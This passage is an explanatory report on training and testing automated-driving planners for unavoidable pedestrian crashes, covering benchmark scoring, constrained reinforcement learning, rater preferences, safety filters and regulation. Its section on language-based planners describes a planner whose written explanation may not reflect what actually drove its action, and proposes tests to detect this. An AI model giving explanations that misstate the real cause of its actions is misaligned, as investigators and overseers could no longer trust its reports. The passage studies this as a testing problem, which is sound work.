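Imitation can also fail when drivers respond in different ways. Suppose the van and C are not there, so a driver could pass A and B on either side. Half the recorded drivers swerve 2 m to the left and half swerve 2 m to the right, and all of them brake at 4.3 m/s², the most their tyres allow while steering that hard. If training minimises the average squared distance between the network's path and the recorded ones, the path with the lowest error is the mean of the recordings, which goes straight ahead while braking at 4.3 m/s². The car then hits A and B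 at 35 km/h, which is 8 km/h faster than if it had braked fully in a straight line.

Averaging a stop with a swerve causes a similar problem. If half the drivers brake in their lane and half swerve 2 m, the mean is a 1 m shift, which takes a typical car slightly over the centre line without clearing both people. Training on squared error favours this path even though no driver took it, because its errors for one driver from each group total 2 (1 + 1), whereas copying either group gives a total of 4 (0 + 4).

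An imitation planner learns its value judgements from recorded drivers, most of whom were reacting rather than making a moral choice. The engineers who select the recordings add their own judgements about which drivers are worth copying. Both sets of judgements end up in the network's parameters, where nobody can read them directly.

### Proposing several paths

A planner can avoid averaging by proposing several paths and choosing one. Some planners use diffusion models, which refine random noise into a plausible path. Different noise can lead to different manoeuvres, so a left swerve and a right swerve remain separate options. Other planners, such as *iPad* (2025) and *SparseDriveV2* (2026), learn to score a set of proposals.

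In the three-pedestrian case, such a planner could consider full braking, the half-metre shift and the swerve without blending them. The scores would then determine whom the car hits. If a score reflects how often drivers chose a path, the car does what most drivers did. In *iPad*, the training scores come from NAVSIM's rules, so the people who designed that test have in effect written part of the requirement.

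### What a benchmark counts as correct

NAVSIM gives a planner the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and asks for a path. It then simulates the next four seconds, during which the car keeps to that path and everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The original score is

collisions × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The collision term is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The road term is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road. These two terms multiply everything else, so if either is 0, the total is 0 regardless of progress or comfort.

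This works well when a safe path exists. Suppose the car approaches at 40 km/h, brakes hard and stops 2 m short of A and B. If the braking builds up to 6 m/s² in 0.3 s, it changes at 20 m/s³. *iPad* gives a comfort limit of 8.37 m/s³, so the car loses its comfort points. It may also lose the points for time to collision, which require at least a second to spare at every moment. But it still scores more than a car that hits someone.

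At 50 km/h, every option leads to a collision. A moving car that hits people in front of it would presumably be at fault, even if a van had hidden them. The score would then be zero for braking into A and B at 27 km/h, continuing into them at 50 km/h, or swerving into C. Training only on this score would not teach a planner to brake once a collision was certain, or to hit fewer people.

The second version of NAVSIM adds a term for driving on the wrong side of the road, which multiplies the rest of the score. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), this term is 1 for less than 2 m of wrong-way travel, 0.5 for 2 to 6 m, and 0 beyond that. If C were absent, a car that swerved into the empty opposite lane might avoid hitting both A and B, but it would need about 8 m to stop after passing them, so it would probably score zero, the same as if it had run them over.

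An exception in the second version can make matters worse. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that if the recorded human driver scored 0 on any term, the planner automatically gets 1 for it. This is a reasonable way to handle faulty data and to excuse crossing a line when that was needed to get round an obstacle. But suppose the human driver braked and hit A and B. The planner could then hit them without penalty and would earn more progress points by not braking, while a swerve that saved them would still score zero. If the human driver had swerved instead, the planner could swerve without penalty and the collision would score zero. A scene like this may never get past NAVSIM's filters, but it shows how much the definition of correct driving can depend on what one person did.

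NAVSIM takes its weights of 5, 5 and 2 from an existing rule-based planner and a 2023 competition. It reports that the top three teams in its own competition would have kept their places if the weights had been equal. This result is reassuring about the weights, but it doesn't address the score of zero for every serious collision, which matters more to A, B and C.

Xu and colleagues have other objections to using this score in rare situations. A car may have good reason to drive partly off the road in an emergency, and comfort should matter much less than safety when a scooter rider falls in front of it. Time to collision is also hard to measure for something without a fixed shape, such as a flock of birds.

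### Penalties and limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a planner drives in simulation, receives a numerical reward based on what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. Developers have to decide what to reward, but they do not need a recording of somebody handling the three-pedestrian case well. They can simulate the case thousands of times, including the collisions, so that the planner learns that early braking leads to gentler impacts.

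The usual method subtracts a penalty for risk from the reward for progress, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In this invented example, a planner can pass the van in three ways.

| Speed past the van | Reward for progress | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1.4 |
| Moderate | 9 | 0.9 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.3 |

With a penalty of 1 point per unit of risk, driving fast scores best, at 8.6 points. With a penalty of 3 points, the moderate speed scores best, at 6.3. But if someone later doubles the reward for progress, perhaps to stop the car from driving too slowly on empty roads, driving fast scores best again, and the car takes more risk around pedestrians even though the penalty hasn't changed.

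The alternative is to set a separate limit on risk. The planner maximises its expected total reward *J* while keeping its expected total risk cost *D* at or below a limit *η*:

maximise *J*(π) subject to *D*(π) ≤ *η*

where π is the planner's policy, meaning its way of choosing an action in each situation. A training program can solve this by turning the limit into a penalty whose size adjusts itself:

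max over π, min over *λ* ≥ 0, of *J*(π) − *λ*(*D*(π) − *η*)

The multiplier *λ* sets how much reward the planner loses per unit of risk. When the planner exceeds the limit, the program raises *λ*, so risky behaviour receives less reward. When the planner is within the limit, the program lowers *λ*, though never below zero. With a limit of 1.0 in the example, *λ* rises to about 2, the point at which driving fast stops being the best option. If the reward for progress is doubled, *λ* rises to about 4, and the planner still meets the limit.

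A limit is easier to discuss in public than a penalty, because people can debate how much risk is acceptable without knowing how the reward works. But the limit in this formula applies to the average over many journeys. If an emergency happened once in 100,000 journeys and added a cost of 1, it would raise the average by only 0.00001, so a planner could stay within the limit while handling every such emergency badly. Once A and B have stepped out, *λ* acts as an ordinary penalty whose size depends mostly on routine traffic.

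### The 2025 study of ethics-aware reinforcement learning

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied such a limit to the risks a car imposes on everyone around it. They later retitled the study *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. They cite ranking road users by priority as earlier work by other researchers, but their own planner, EthicAR, uses a weighted sum.

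EthicAR chooses a sideways position, a speed, and a time of up to two seconds to reach them. Conventional software then draws a smooth path and operates the steering and pedals. The network receives the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and up to four pedestrians or cyclists, which would be enough for A, B and C. It also keeps a short history, because one snapshot cannot show how a situation is developing.

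The risk cost uses Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formulas and gives equal weight to their three terms for average risk, inequality and greatest harm. On the invented figures from the previous section, with an exponent of 1, the cost would be about 1.27 for braking and 1.40 for swerving, so it would favour braking. The reward contains further value judgements. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting a vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as leaving the road. This penalty applies once, when the drive ends, so hitting both A and B loses no more points than hitting C.

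Li and Okhrin set the chance of a collision to zero if a person's most likely path never overlaps the car's, however uncertain the forecast. If the paths do overlap, the chance depends on the distance between the car and the person's expected position, divided by the uncertainty. For someone just inside the edge of a 2 m wide car's path, the formula gives about 14% when the standard deviation is 0.5 m and 88% when it is 2 m. In these two cases, 50% and 34% of the person's possible positions actually fall within the car's width. Li and Okhrin's planner can therefore give too much weight, or none, to people whose movements are hard to predict, while the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues can give them too little.

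Dangerous moments are rare even in simulation. Li and Okhrin found that the risk cost was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, so a network trained on randomly chosen moments would rarely encounter the dangerous ones. They therefore used prioritised experience replay. The training program stores past moments and repeats those where the network made the largest errors in predicting the reward or the risk cost, giving more weight to whichever error is larger. This makes better use of rare events, but the program can repeat a moment when several pedestrians step out together only if the training scenarios include one.

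Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenarios from Waymo's recordings for 1.5 million 0.1-second steps, or about 42 hours of simulated driving, and tested it on 75 others. They compared it with versions that lacked the memory, the replay or the limit, and with "selfish" versions that counted only the car's own risk. The table shows the average risk for a limit of 0.6, the strictest they tried.

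| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Penalty in the reward, everyone's risk | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Limit, without memory | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Limit, without replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR, own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Counting risk in any form made a large difference. The version with the limit but no replay did only about as well as the one with a simple penalty, so EthicAR's advantage seems to come from combining the limit, the replay and the memory. When Li and Okhrin compared the versions during training, only EthicAR learned to stay within the limit.

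Results varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation of EthicAR's risk to others was 0.074, slightly more than the average. Li and Okhrin also write that stricter limits reduced this risk in both modes, but the selfish version's risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099. Protecting others did not always make the car safer either, since at the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, 0.025 against 0.031.

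The study reports no emergency in which several pedestrians step out at once. Its four detailed examples are ordinary conflicts, including a cyclist on a narrow road and vehicles turning across each other's paths. In the cyclist example, the planner without a risk cost squeezed past against heavy oncoming traffic, while EthicAR stayed behind. This is evidence about how the planners drive in the lead-up to an emergency, but not in the last second. Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR's accelerations stayed within comfortable limits. Under the guideline they use, accelerations below 1 m/s² are comfortable and those up to 2 m/s² are tolerable in more dynamic situations, whereas A and B require braking at 6 m/s². EthicAR's collision forecasts also used pedestrians' recorded movements with random noise added, so training never included real doubt about whether someone would freeze or jump back.

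The November 2025 version of the study claims that its planner had 25% to 45% fewer conflicts than comparison planners that completed as many journeys, across two benchmarks and five training runs. Conflicts are much more common than collisions, so this claim also concerns everyday driving.

In this method, Li and Okhrin made the value judgements when they chose equal weights, the point values and the limit, all of which are in their published code. After training, though, the network's parameters determine what the car does, and they may not reflect the formula accurately in situations that training did not cover.

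### Rating several acceptable paths

Designers can use people's judgments of possible paths in place of a formula. Xu and colleagues had expert raters score three five-second paths from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) at a critical moment in each of their recordings. They published the scores for the 479 recordings in their validation set. A planner does well on their measure, the Rater Feedback Score, if its path is close to ones the raters scored highly, even if the recorded driver did something else.

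In the three-pedestrian case, raters might give 8 to full braking, 9 to braking with a half-metre shift, and 2 to swerving into C. A planner could then score well by braking with or without the shift. The highly rated paths resemble the set of acceptable actions that a rulebook defines, except that the raters' reasons are not recorded. Rating several paths also avoids the averaging problem, provided the scoring compares the planner's path with each rated path separately.

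Three ratings cover only a small part of what a car could do. If nobody rated a shift of 0.8 m, its score is estimated from nearby paths, even though a few centimetres may determine whether the car hits B. Xu and colleagues also made sure that at least one path in each case scored above 6. That is sensible when a good path exists, but when every path injures somebody, a high score shows only that a path was better than the others.

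The raters make the value judgements here, following the company's instructions. Others can read the ratings to check whether raters agreed and whether they treated C differently from A and B. However, if two groups of raters disagreed completely about C, their scores could average 5, the same as if raters were generally indifferent.

### Learning from comparisons in unavoidable crashes

People often find it easier to compare two options than to give each a number. A common way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a score *R* and assumes that the probability of someone preferring X to Y is

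1/(1 + *e*^−(*R*(X) − *R*(Y)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a score that is higher by 1 gives about 73%. Training finds the scores that best fit people's choices, and reinforcement learning then uses those scores as rewards. Direct preference optimisation, which *DriveDPO* (2025) adapts for driving, trains the planner on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried comparisons on unavoidable crashes. They wrote 200 scenarios and described each by 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians it would hit on each path. The planner could go straight or swerve left or right. Mbrice and colleagues disabled braking, reasoning that their system would take over only when braking could not prevent a collision. In the three-pedestrian case, disabling braking would remove the best way to reduce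 harm.

Mbrice and colleagues defined the correct answer as the path that hit the fewest pedestrians. When the planner learned directly from a reward based on the situation, it was up to 90.3% accurate. When its reward came mostly from two human raters' comparisons, it chose correctly in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). No score on 40 scenarios comes to exactly 90.3%, so the higher figure probably comes from a different set or an average. The researchers conclude that their raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering harm towards someone, and that the planner learned this preference faithfully.

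The results don't fit that explanation well. The planner that learned from the raters often swerved right but never left, even though left was the correct answer in half the scenarios. A dislike of redirecting harm should have discouraged both. Mbrice and colleagues also report that their model of the raters' preferences overfitted, learning noise in the data. A training fault seems at least as likely as a moral preference. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few to support conclusions about people in general.

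Even so, their experiment separates two aims that designers could easily confuse. Designers who want to apply a principle, such as harming the fewest people, have already made the value judgement, so asking raters to compare crashes can only add error. But if they want to find out what people consider acceptable, a low match with that principle is not a failure. A project has to choose its aim before it can interpret a figure like 42.5%.

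### Turning ranked rules into rewards

A rule hierarchy is harder to teach than a single principle because reinforcement learning needs one number, and a hierarchy has several scores ranked by priority. One solution is to give the higher rule such a large weight that no gain on a lower rule can outweigh it. Mbrice and colleagues did something similar in an optional part of their system, which subtracts 100 points whenever the car swerves into a pedestrian. That penalty is larger than any reward the car could earn.

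If designers rank the ban on entering C's lane above the rule to minimise the energy transferred to people, they could subtract 1,000 points for entering the lane and one point for each kilojoule transferred. Braking then scores −4.1 and the ideal swerve scores about −1,003, so the planner brakes, as the ranking requires. If B has only just stepped past the edge of the van, the half-metre shift scores −2.1, which is better than braking.

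This stops working once the outcomes are uncertain. The shift gains 2 points over braking in a straight line, but a 0.2% chance of drifting into C's lane would cancel the gain. A planner with slightly imprecise steering would never make the shift, even though the rule was meant to prevent sharp swerves. With a smaller weight, a large enough saving in energy could justify entering C's lane, which breaks the ranking. Setting a separate limit for each rule avoids this choice, but someone must then decide how much risk of breaking each rule is acceptable.

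A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, and converting it into a single reward removes that freedom. The engineers who do the conversion may therefore settle a question that the regulator deliberately left open. It is worth publishing the reward's weights alongside the rulebook, so that readers can distinguish the engineers' judgement from the regulator's.

### Planners that reason in words

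Many recent planners use a model trained on text and images. Such a model might have learned that children run out near ice-cream vans, even if no driving recording shows it. Xu and colleagues' examples include DriveGPT4, which predicts a vehicle's controls and explains its actions, and DriveVLM, which works through a series of written steps before choosing a path. *HERMES* (2026) applies models of this kind to Waymo's recordings of rare and dangerous situations, and *BLUE* (2026) examines how driving models can use language efficiently.

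These planners seem close to Goodall's third phase because they can give a reason for what they do. But he wanted a way to uncover the logic behind a network's decision, and a fluent explanation may not reveal it. For example, a planner might write "two pedestrians ahead, braking" and then brake because of the van. The explanation would match the action, even though the planner would have braked without A and B there.

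Developers can test for this by changing one thing at a time. They could remove A and B from the images and see whether the car still brakes. They could also replace the written reason with "the road is clear" before the planner chooses its path. If the path stays the same, the words had little influence on it. Both tests are needed because a planner could respond correctly to pedestrians even if its written reasons had no effect on its driving.

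The usual benchmarks don't test whether a planner's explanations are true. NAVSIM, which *BLUE* uses alongside three benchmarks in a driving simulator, scores only the path, and so does Waymo's Rater Feedback Score. A planner that gave a false reason for every decision would score the same as one that drove identically and gave true reasons. A good score is therefore no reason to accept a planner's explanation as true after a crash, though an investigator could still use it as a lead and compare it with the car's record of what it detected and when.

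It is also harder to trace the value judgements in these planners. Some come from the model's training text, which may include arguments for and against steering towards C. Others come from the driving data and from the prompt, the written instructions that developers give the model. A prompt such as "never enter a lane where someone is standing" is easy to read, but the model may misread it or fail to apply it. SanDRA guards against this by using formulas to check the language model's decision itself, whatever explanation the model gives.

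### Whether examples are enough

Some people hope that a planner given enough examples will work out for itself how to act correctly. Machine translation offers some support for this, since programs learned to write good sentences from text that nobody had annotated with grammar. Human drivers also learn much of what they know from examples, and few could write down the rules they follow.

One objection is that recordings show what drivers did, which may not be what they should have done. If most drivers pass parked vans at 50 km/h, a car that imitates them learns to do the same. Recording better drivers would improve the data, but choosing them requires a standard of good driving that doesn't come from the recordings.

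A deeper problem is that the same examples can fit different rules. Imagine a million recordings in which one person steps into the road and a careful driver brakes in a straight line, whether the opposite lane is empty or full of traffic. These recordings fit the rule "always brake in your lane", but they may fit "hit as few people as possible" and "protect whoever faces the greatest risk" equally well. The rules disagree only when avoiding some people means hitting others, so another million recordings of the same kind would not distinguish between them. What the network does with A, B and C would then depend on incidental details of its design and training.

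Designers could add examples of the disputed cases, but somebody would have to label them. The comparison with translation fails here because people do not agree about the ideal swerve the way fluent speakers mostly agree on whether a sentence is correct. If half the raters prefer braking and half prefer swerving into C, the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same score, and the planner's choice depends on small errors in training. Asking ten times as many people would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

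Examples are still a good way to teach a decision that people have already made. A regulator who decides that cars must not steer into an occupied lane can have developers simulate thousands of versions of the three-pedestrian case, with different speeds, gaps and numbers of people, and label them all to match that decision. The network may then apply the decision to situations that a written rule describes badly, such as a lane that is half visible. But the examples have to include cases with five or ten people in the car's own lane, and the regulator has to decide how to label those too.

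## How can the trained planner be constrained and tested?

Even if a regulator labels thousands of simulated emergencies, nobody can read a network's parameters to confirm that it learned the regulator's decision. Developers can instead put a separate check between the planner and the brakes, and they can test the whole car in many situations before and after its release.

### A check between the planner and the brakes

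A runtime safety filter is software that can replace the planner's chosen action while the car is driving. Several times a second, the planner proposes a path, and the filter predicts where each person could be over the next few seconds. If the path would keep the car clear of all those positions, the filter passes it to the steering and brakes. Otherwise it substitutes a fallback, usually full braking in the lane. The check can use formulas such as those for safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and engineers can analyse it line by line.

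A well-designed filter acts before a collision is close. It accepts a path only if the car could follow it for one more cycle and still avoid a collision by braking fully. If full braking would prevent a collision at the start and the predictions are right, the car can always avoid one by braking. If the filter's predictions include hypothetical pedestrians who may step out from behind the van 15 m ahead, it slows the car to 43 km/h before A and B appear.

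If designers leave out the imaginary pedestrians, the filter accepts 50 km/h until A and B appear, and then every path fails the check at once. The table compares two ways of handling this. The simple filter brakes in a straight line whenever it predicts contact with anyone. The comparing filter accepts a proposal that stays in the lane, lowers the total risk and raises nobody's risk more than 0.01 above their risk under straight braking. B has just stepped past the edge of the van.

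| Planner's proposal | Result with the simple filter | Result with the comparing filter |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at 50 km/h | Brakes, hits A and B | Brakes, hits A and B |
| Brake with a half-metre shift | Brakes straight, hits A and B | Accepts the shift, hits only A |
| Ideal swerve | Brakes straight, hits A and B | Brakes straight, hits A and B |

In the second row, the simple filter makes the outcome worse because it rejects a path that hits one person and substitutes one that hits two. Besides accepting or rejecting paths, a filter therefore needs to rank them for cases in which every path fails.

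That order is a value judgement, and it overrides whatever the planner learned. If a manufacturer trains its planner to hit as few people as possible and then adds the comparing filter, the filter will block the swerve into C in the very emergencies it trained the planner to handle. Anyone who wants to know how the car treats C has to read both the filter's rules and the planner's reward.

China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. It sets an order of preference for where a car should stop when it can no longer continue its journey. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a car that needs no human backup must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A similar list could define what a filter does when it cannot avoid everyone.

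A filter also takes time to run, and an extra 0.05 s of delay means the car hits A and B about 2 km/h faster. A filter gives much less protection if it relies on the same sensors and software as the planner. Suppose the planner fails in one emergency in 1,000, and the filter misses one in 100 of those failures. If the two fail independently, the car fails in one emergency in 100,000. But if half of the planner's failures happen because the shared perception software did not detect somebody, the filter misses all of those too, and the car fails in about one emergency in 2,000. A filter with its own radar or lidar processing would share fewer of these errors.

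### How quickly the test cases multiply

Testers have to put pedestrians in front of the car to see how the planner and filter behave together, and the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly. Suppose each pedestrian can start at any of ten moments within a second, move at any of five speeds and emerge from any of six hidden positions. That gives 10 × 5 × 6 = 300 possibilities for one pedestrian. Allowing each pedestrian to run on, freeze or jump back triples that to 900.

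| Pedestrians | Start times, speeds and positions | With three reactions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 900 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 810,000 |
| 3 | 27 million | 729 million |

These totals count a swap of two people's starting conditions as a new case, which matters if one is a child. They also leave out the car's speed, the weather and the light. Setting up and running all 27 million cases on a test track, at ten minutes each, would take more than 500 years. Simulation is much faster, but testers still have to choose which cases to run. They learn most from cases near a boundary, such as someone stepping out at almost exactly the stopping distance, or C standing just outside the car's path.

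Foretellix's *Crossing VRU group* documents an existing simulated test scenario in which one to ten pedestrians or other vulnerable road users cross together. Testers can vary eleven settings, including the group's size, its direction, how long it waits, and whether it crosses steadily, stops partway or turns back. The software divides each setting's values into bands and records which bands the tests have covered. The bands can be combined in about 2 billion ways, but the manual defines no coverage measure for combinations. Since no setting has more than 14 bands, as few as 14 well-chosen runs could cover every band of every setting. A report of full coverage would then be accurate but give little evidence of how the settings interact.

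The bands are also wide for an emergency. One of them covers every case in which the group starts between 1 and 1.5 s ahead of the car. If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes fully, it is still moving at about 30 km/h when it hits people who step out 1 s ahead, but it stops before reaching people who step out 1.45 s ahead. A single run at either time is enough to cover the band.

The scenario has one group starting from one side of the road, so it could represent A and B but would need a second group for C to reproduce the three-pedestrian case. Its two built-in checks concern the test itself, reporting an error if the group barely moves or sets off after the car has passed. Neither check fails a car for hitting all ten people, so testers have to add their own standard for the car's decision.

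### Official tests with dummies

Official pedestrian tests are simpler. Euro NCAP's long-standing scenarios use one pedestrian dummy at a time. In the scenario closest to this case, a child-sized dummy emerges from behind parked cars. It is unclear whether any official test now uses several pedestrians, because Euro NCAP revised its programme for 2026 and approval authorities can devise their own scenarios.

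According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, test dummies can ride on self-driving platforms that a car can safely run over, and testers can measure a vehicle's position to within 1 cm. Three of these dummies could stand in for pedestrians A, B and C. Newer vehicle rules let EU regulators retest cars already on sale under a wide range of conditions. An authority could therefore stage the three-pedestrian case without telling the manufacturer the distances in advance.

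A single-dummy test is still useful, because a car that brakes late for one person will brake late for three. But it cannot show whether the car would swerve away from one person into another. A car that steers round the dummy and stops in an empty lane gets full marks, even though the same manoeuvre would hit pedestrian C in the scenario with several pedestrians.

### Scoring a test with several acceptable answers

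Most tests have one right answer, such as stopping before the dummy. In the three-pedestrian case, a regulator might accept either braking in a straight line or braking with a small sideways shift, so the scoring has to allow both. It can do this by forbidding some actions and setting limits on the rest.

The requirement determines which actions are forbidden. Under the sample requirement for this case, a car fails, whatever its impact speed, if it enters C's lane while C could be hit there or if it drives on after contact before a human has checked.

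The limit on impact speed should depend on the distance at which people appear. A tester can calculate it from the minimum braking in the sample requirement, which is 90% of what the tyres can supply, or 5.4 m/s²:

√(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vδ*))

Here *v* is the initial speed, *a* is the minimum braking, *d* is the distance to the person and *δ* is the delay of 0.25 s. For an initial speed of 50 km/h, the limit on impact speed is 40 km/h for someone 10 m ahead, 30 km/h at 15 m and 22 km/h at 18 m. A fixed limit of 30 km/h would fail a car that braked perfectly for someone 10 m ahead, since it would still hit the person at 39 km/h. At 18 m, the same limit would pass a car that hit someone at 29 km/h when full braking would have cut the speed to 16 km/h. The test should allow no contact when the person is far enough away for full braking to stop the car in time.

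Speed limits alone do not protect each person, because a car could needlessly hit B at a permitted speed. The tester can run the same emergency 1,000 times in simulation, varying only how people react, and record how often and how fast the car hits each person. This gives separate risks for A, B and C. The car passes if no one's risk exceeds their risk under straight braking by more than 0.01.

The last part of the score concerns consistency. Engineers call the approach metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody agrees on the right answer to a case but people do agree on how the answers to two similar cases should be related. For example:

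- Changing the colour of C's coat should make no difference to the car's path.
- Adding a second person beside C should never make the car more likely to steer towards them.
- Adding a bystander far from any danger should not change the choice between braking and swerving.

The third check would have caught the problem with the inequality measure in Geisslinger's cost function, where a distant bystander makes swerving look fairer.

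Some small changes in the pedestrians' positions should alter the car's path. If B takes one more step, a half-metre shift may no longer clear B, and the car has good reason to stop shifting. A tester who finds that a small change reverses the planner's decision therefore has to check whether any limit or predicted collision also changed. If A moves 2 cm and the car switches from braking to swerving while every risk stays almost the same, the planner is probably reacting to noise.

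Consistency matters even when the planner is choosing between two acceptable actions. Suppose the car makes the half-metre shift in 50 of 100 nearly identical runs and brakes in a straight line in the other 50. Every run passes, but whether B is hit depends on random variation in the planner. A regulator could remove this problem by requiring the shift whenever it is clearly available, but the planner would then need a reliable way to recognise those cases.

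### What 3,000 successful trials can show

Suppose a car completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000 and smaller when *p* is higher. The result therefore supports a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. When every trial succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

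With one failure in 3,000 trials, the data support only a failure rate below about 1 in 630. The tester would need about 4,740 trials with a single failure to get back to 1 in 1,000. After fixing the software, the developers need to test it on new cases. They have adjusted the car to the original 3,000 trials, so a second run without failures on those trials would provide little evidence of how the car performs in new ones.

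The calculation also assumes that each trial gives new information. Suppose the tester created the 3,000 trials by making 100 slight variations of each of 30 street layouts. If the layout almost always determines whether the car copes, the tester has in effect run only 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. Likewise, if only 30 of the trials include a wheelchair user, the failure rate for wheelchair users could still be nearly 10% even though the car never failed in those trials.

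The result applies only to the kinds of situation the tester sampled. Three thousand successful tests in daylight provide no statistical evidence about rain at night. They also do not show how often the car will fail per mile, because that depends on how often it meets such emergencies.

### Whether simulated pedestrians move like people

A simulator can easily produce 3,000 emergencies, but they are only useful if the pedestrians behave realistically. Many simulators, including NAVSIM, avoid having to model this behavior by replaying recorded movements. Replayed pedestrians move realistically until the tested car does something different from the recorded one. After that, they may walk into a car that any real person would have seen.

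A replay leaves out the most important reaction for A and B, which is jumping back as the car swerves. A programmed dummy on a test track leaves it out too. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that it takes particular effort to prove a test represents real traffic when the system being tested predicts how other people will behave.

Simulated pedestrians also have to move realistically as groups. If a simulator moved a parent and child independently, each could match the real statistics perfectly while the pair split up far too often. Checking individuals would miss this error, so testers also have to compare how simulated and real pairs and groups move.

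Speed needs similar care because Foretellix's software groups recorded speeds into 10 km/h bands, up to 150 km/h. Walking at 5 km/h and jogging at 9 km/h fall into the same band, although the difference may determine whether A and B get clear.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules require manufacturers to validate their virtual tests. For ordinary crossings, manufacturers can compare simulated pedestrians with thousands of recorded ones. They have much less evidence about how groups react in emergencies, because real cases are rare and it would be unethical to drive a car at people to record their reactions. Simulation is therefore stronger evidence of how hard the car will brake, which depends on tyres and software, than of which pedestrians will still be in the road when it arrives.

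### Braking for people who are not there

A cautious filter can cause problems even though an unnecessary stop hits no pedestrians. Real emergencies are so rare that even an accurate filter will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose someone steps out dangerously close on one in 100,000 passes of a parked van, and the filter wrongly detects a person on one in 10,000 passes. The car would then make ten unnecessary emergency stops for each one that protected someone.

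These stops injure people inside the car. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) cites workplace-injury records examined by the news site TechCrunch. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Drivers for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described sudden stops for debris that did not exist. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries at the two companies over 2024 and 2025, from swerving as well as braking.

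Not all of these stops were mistakes. In one case SlashGear describes, the car had braked for children in its path. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven in testing. Both points are fair, but the published counts omit the number of false alarms and the miles each company drove, so they cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

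Some Zoox vehicles also stopped suddenly in what the company calls a "nogo" event, when the automated system shuts down because of an internal problem. A fallback meant to make the car safe therefore created danger itself. In 2024, Fortune reported on a federal investigation of Zoox after its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into the back of them.

Designers have to choose how certain the filter must be before it brakes fully. For A, braking lowers the chance of a serious injury from just over 50% to 13%, a benefit of almost 0.4. Suppose an unnecessary emergency stop does as much harm as a 0.4% chance of seriously injuring somebody. Braking is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that A is real, satisfies

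*p* × 0.4 > (1 − *p*) × 0.004

which means any probability above about 1%. If false stops were ten times as harmful, for example because a motorcyclist was close behind, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

This calculation favours braking on weak evidence, which is why a well-designed car will sometimes stop for a plastic bag, but it doesn't justify poor perception. A manufacturer can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold by improving the sensors, or by braking gently at first and fully once a second sensor confirms the detection. Braking gently at first increases the danger to A and B, since every tenth of a second without full braking raises the impact speed by up to 4 km/h. Testers should always report missed pedestrians and false alarms together, because a car that stopped at every parked van would pass any test that counted only collisions.

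### Safety cases and reports from the road

No set of tests covers everything, so regulators also ask for a safety case. The recitals of the EU's 2022 regulation state that automated driving is too complex for tests alone, and that manufacturers must also provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. The UN rules are the same on this point. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the UN's global regulation, the evidence must come from virtual tests, track tests and driving on real roads.

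For the three-pedestrian case, a manufacturer might claim that its car never causes a worse collision than braking in a straight line would. It would support this with track measurements of the braking delay, simulated groups of pedestrians, and an analysis of what the filter does when every path fails. It should also list the assumptions the claim depends on, such as dry tyres and independent sensors, so that an auditor can challenge each assumption and piece of evidence separately. The method's weakness is that the manufacturer writes the argument, so the auditor also has to look for cases it leaves out.

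The UN rules may need revision. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement. In October, Japan proposed a review of how the rules treat end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing the path. Japan is concerned, among other things, that such a system's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. If testers cannot reproduce a decision, they cannot easily tell whether a small change in the scene reversed it.

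Reporting after release fills some of the gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN guidance includes templates for these reports and thresholds for the events that manufacturers must treat as critical. Regulators can also monitor near misses and risky behaviour to detect problems before anyone is hurt. A European Commission presentation from October 2026 tested such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large collection of American driving data. The distance to the road user ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832.

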